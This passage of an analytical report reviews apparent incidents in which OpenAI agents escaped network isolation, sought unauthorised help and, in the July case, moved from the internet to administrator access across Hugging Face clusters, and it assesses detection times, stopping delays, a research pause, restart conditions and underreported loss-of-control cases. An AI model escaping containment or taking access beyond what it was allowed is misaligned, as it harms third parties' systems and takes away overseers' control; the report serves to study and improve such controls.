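| Agent seeks unauthorised help (P) | hundreds of agents | at least one |
| Route out | open | open, by another route |
| Detection (part of S1) | 11 days after agents reached the internet | within minutes, according to the complaint |
| Stopping the run (the rest of S1) | same day as the alert | about two hours after detection |
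| Lasting response (S2) | tests resumed after two days | broad pause with no fixed end |

The route out was still open, which is the most serious result because network isolation was the strongest part of the plan. It is unclear whether the new design failed. OpenAI wrote in August that some research work was resuming under the new controls while other work still needed upgrades, and the public accounts don't show which group this run belonged to. Either the run had the new controls and they were not enough, or OpenAI was running a capable model in an environment it knew to be weaker. These cases call for different repairs, so the question should stay marked "open" in the tree.

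P was also still open, but its probability is hard to estimate from a single case because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs had passed without an escape. Alignment training also takes time to reach new models.

Detection time had fallen from 11 days to minutes. Stopping the run still took two hours, four times the 30 minutes that responders are supposed to have for the most severe alerts. The system may have rated this alert as less severe, or the responders may have received it late or missed the deadline. OpenAI had said in August that an automatic stop was still under development, and an agent got out before it was finished.

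Two hours would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems. Once inside, though, they went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A more capable model, or one that started with what earlier agents had learned, might need much less time. OpenAI therefore shouldn't assume it will have as much time in future.

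The pause is the clearest improvement in S2, because this time OpenAI stopped far more than the run that had gone wrong. But the pause protects only while it lasts, so later safety depends on how OpenAI restarts. If OpenAI required only that the September route be closed, it would repeat the mistake of July 7. Better conditions for restarting would be that automatic shutdown works in a drill, that testers have tried and failed to get out of the new environment, and that agents given impossible tasks there usually stop and say so.

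Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has met such conditions. The complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Still, if the figures are right, about two thirds of the cases were missing from the public record, so a drop in published incidents after the restart would be weak evidence that the repairs had worked.
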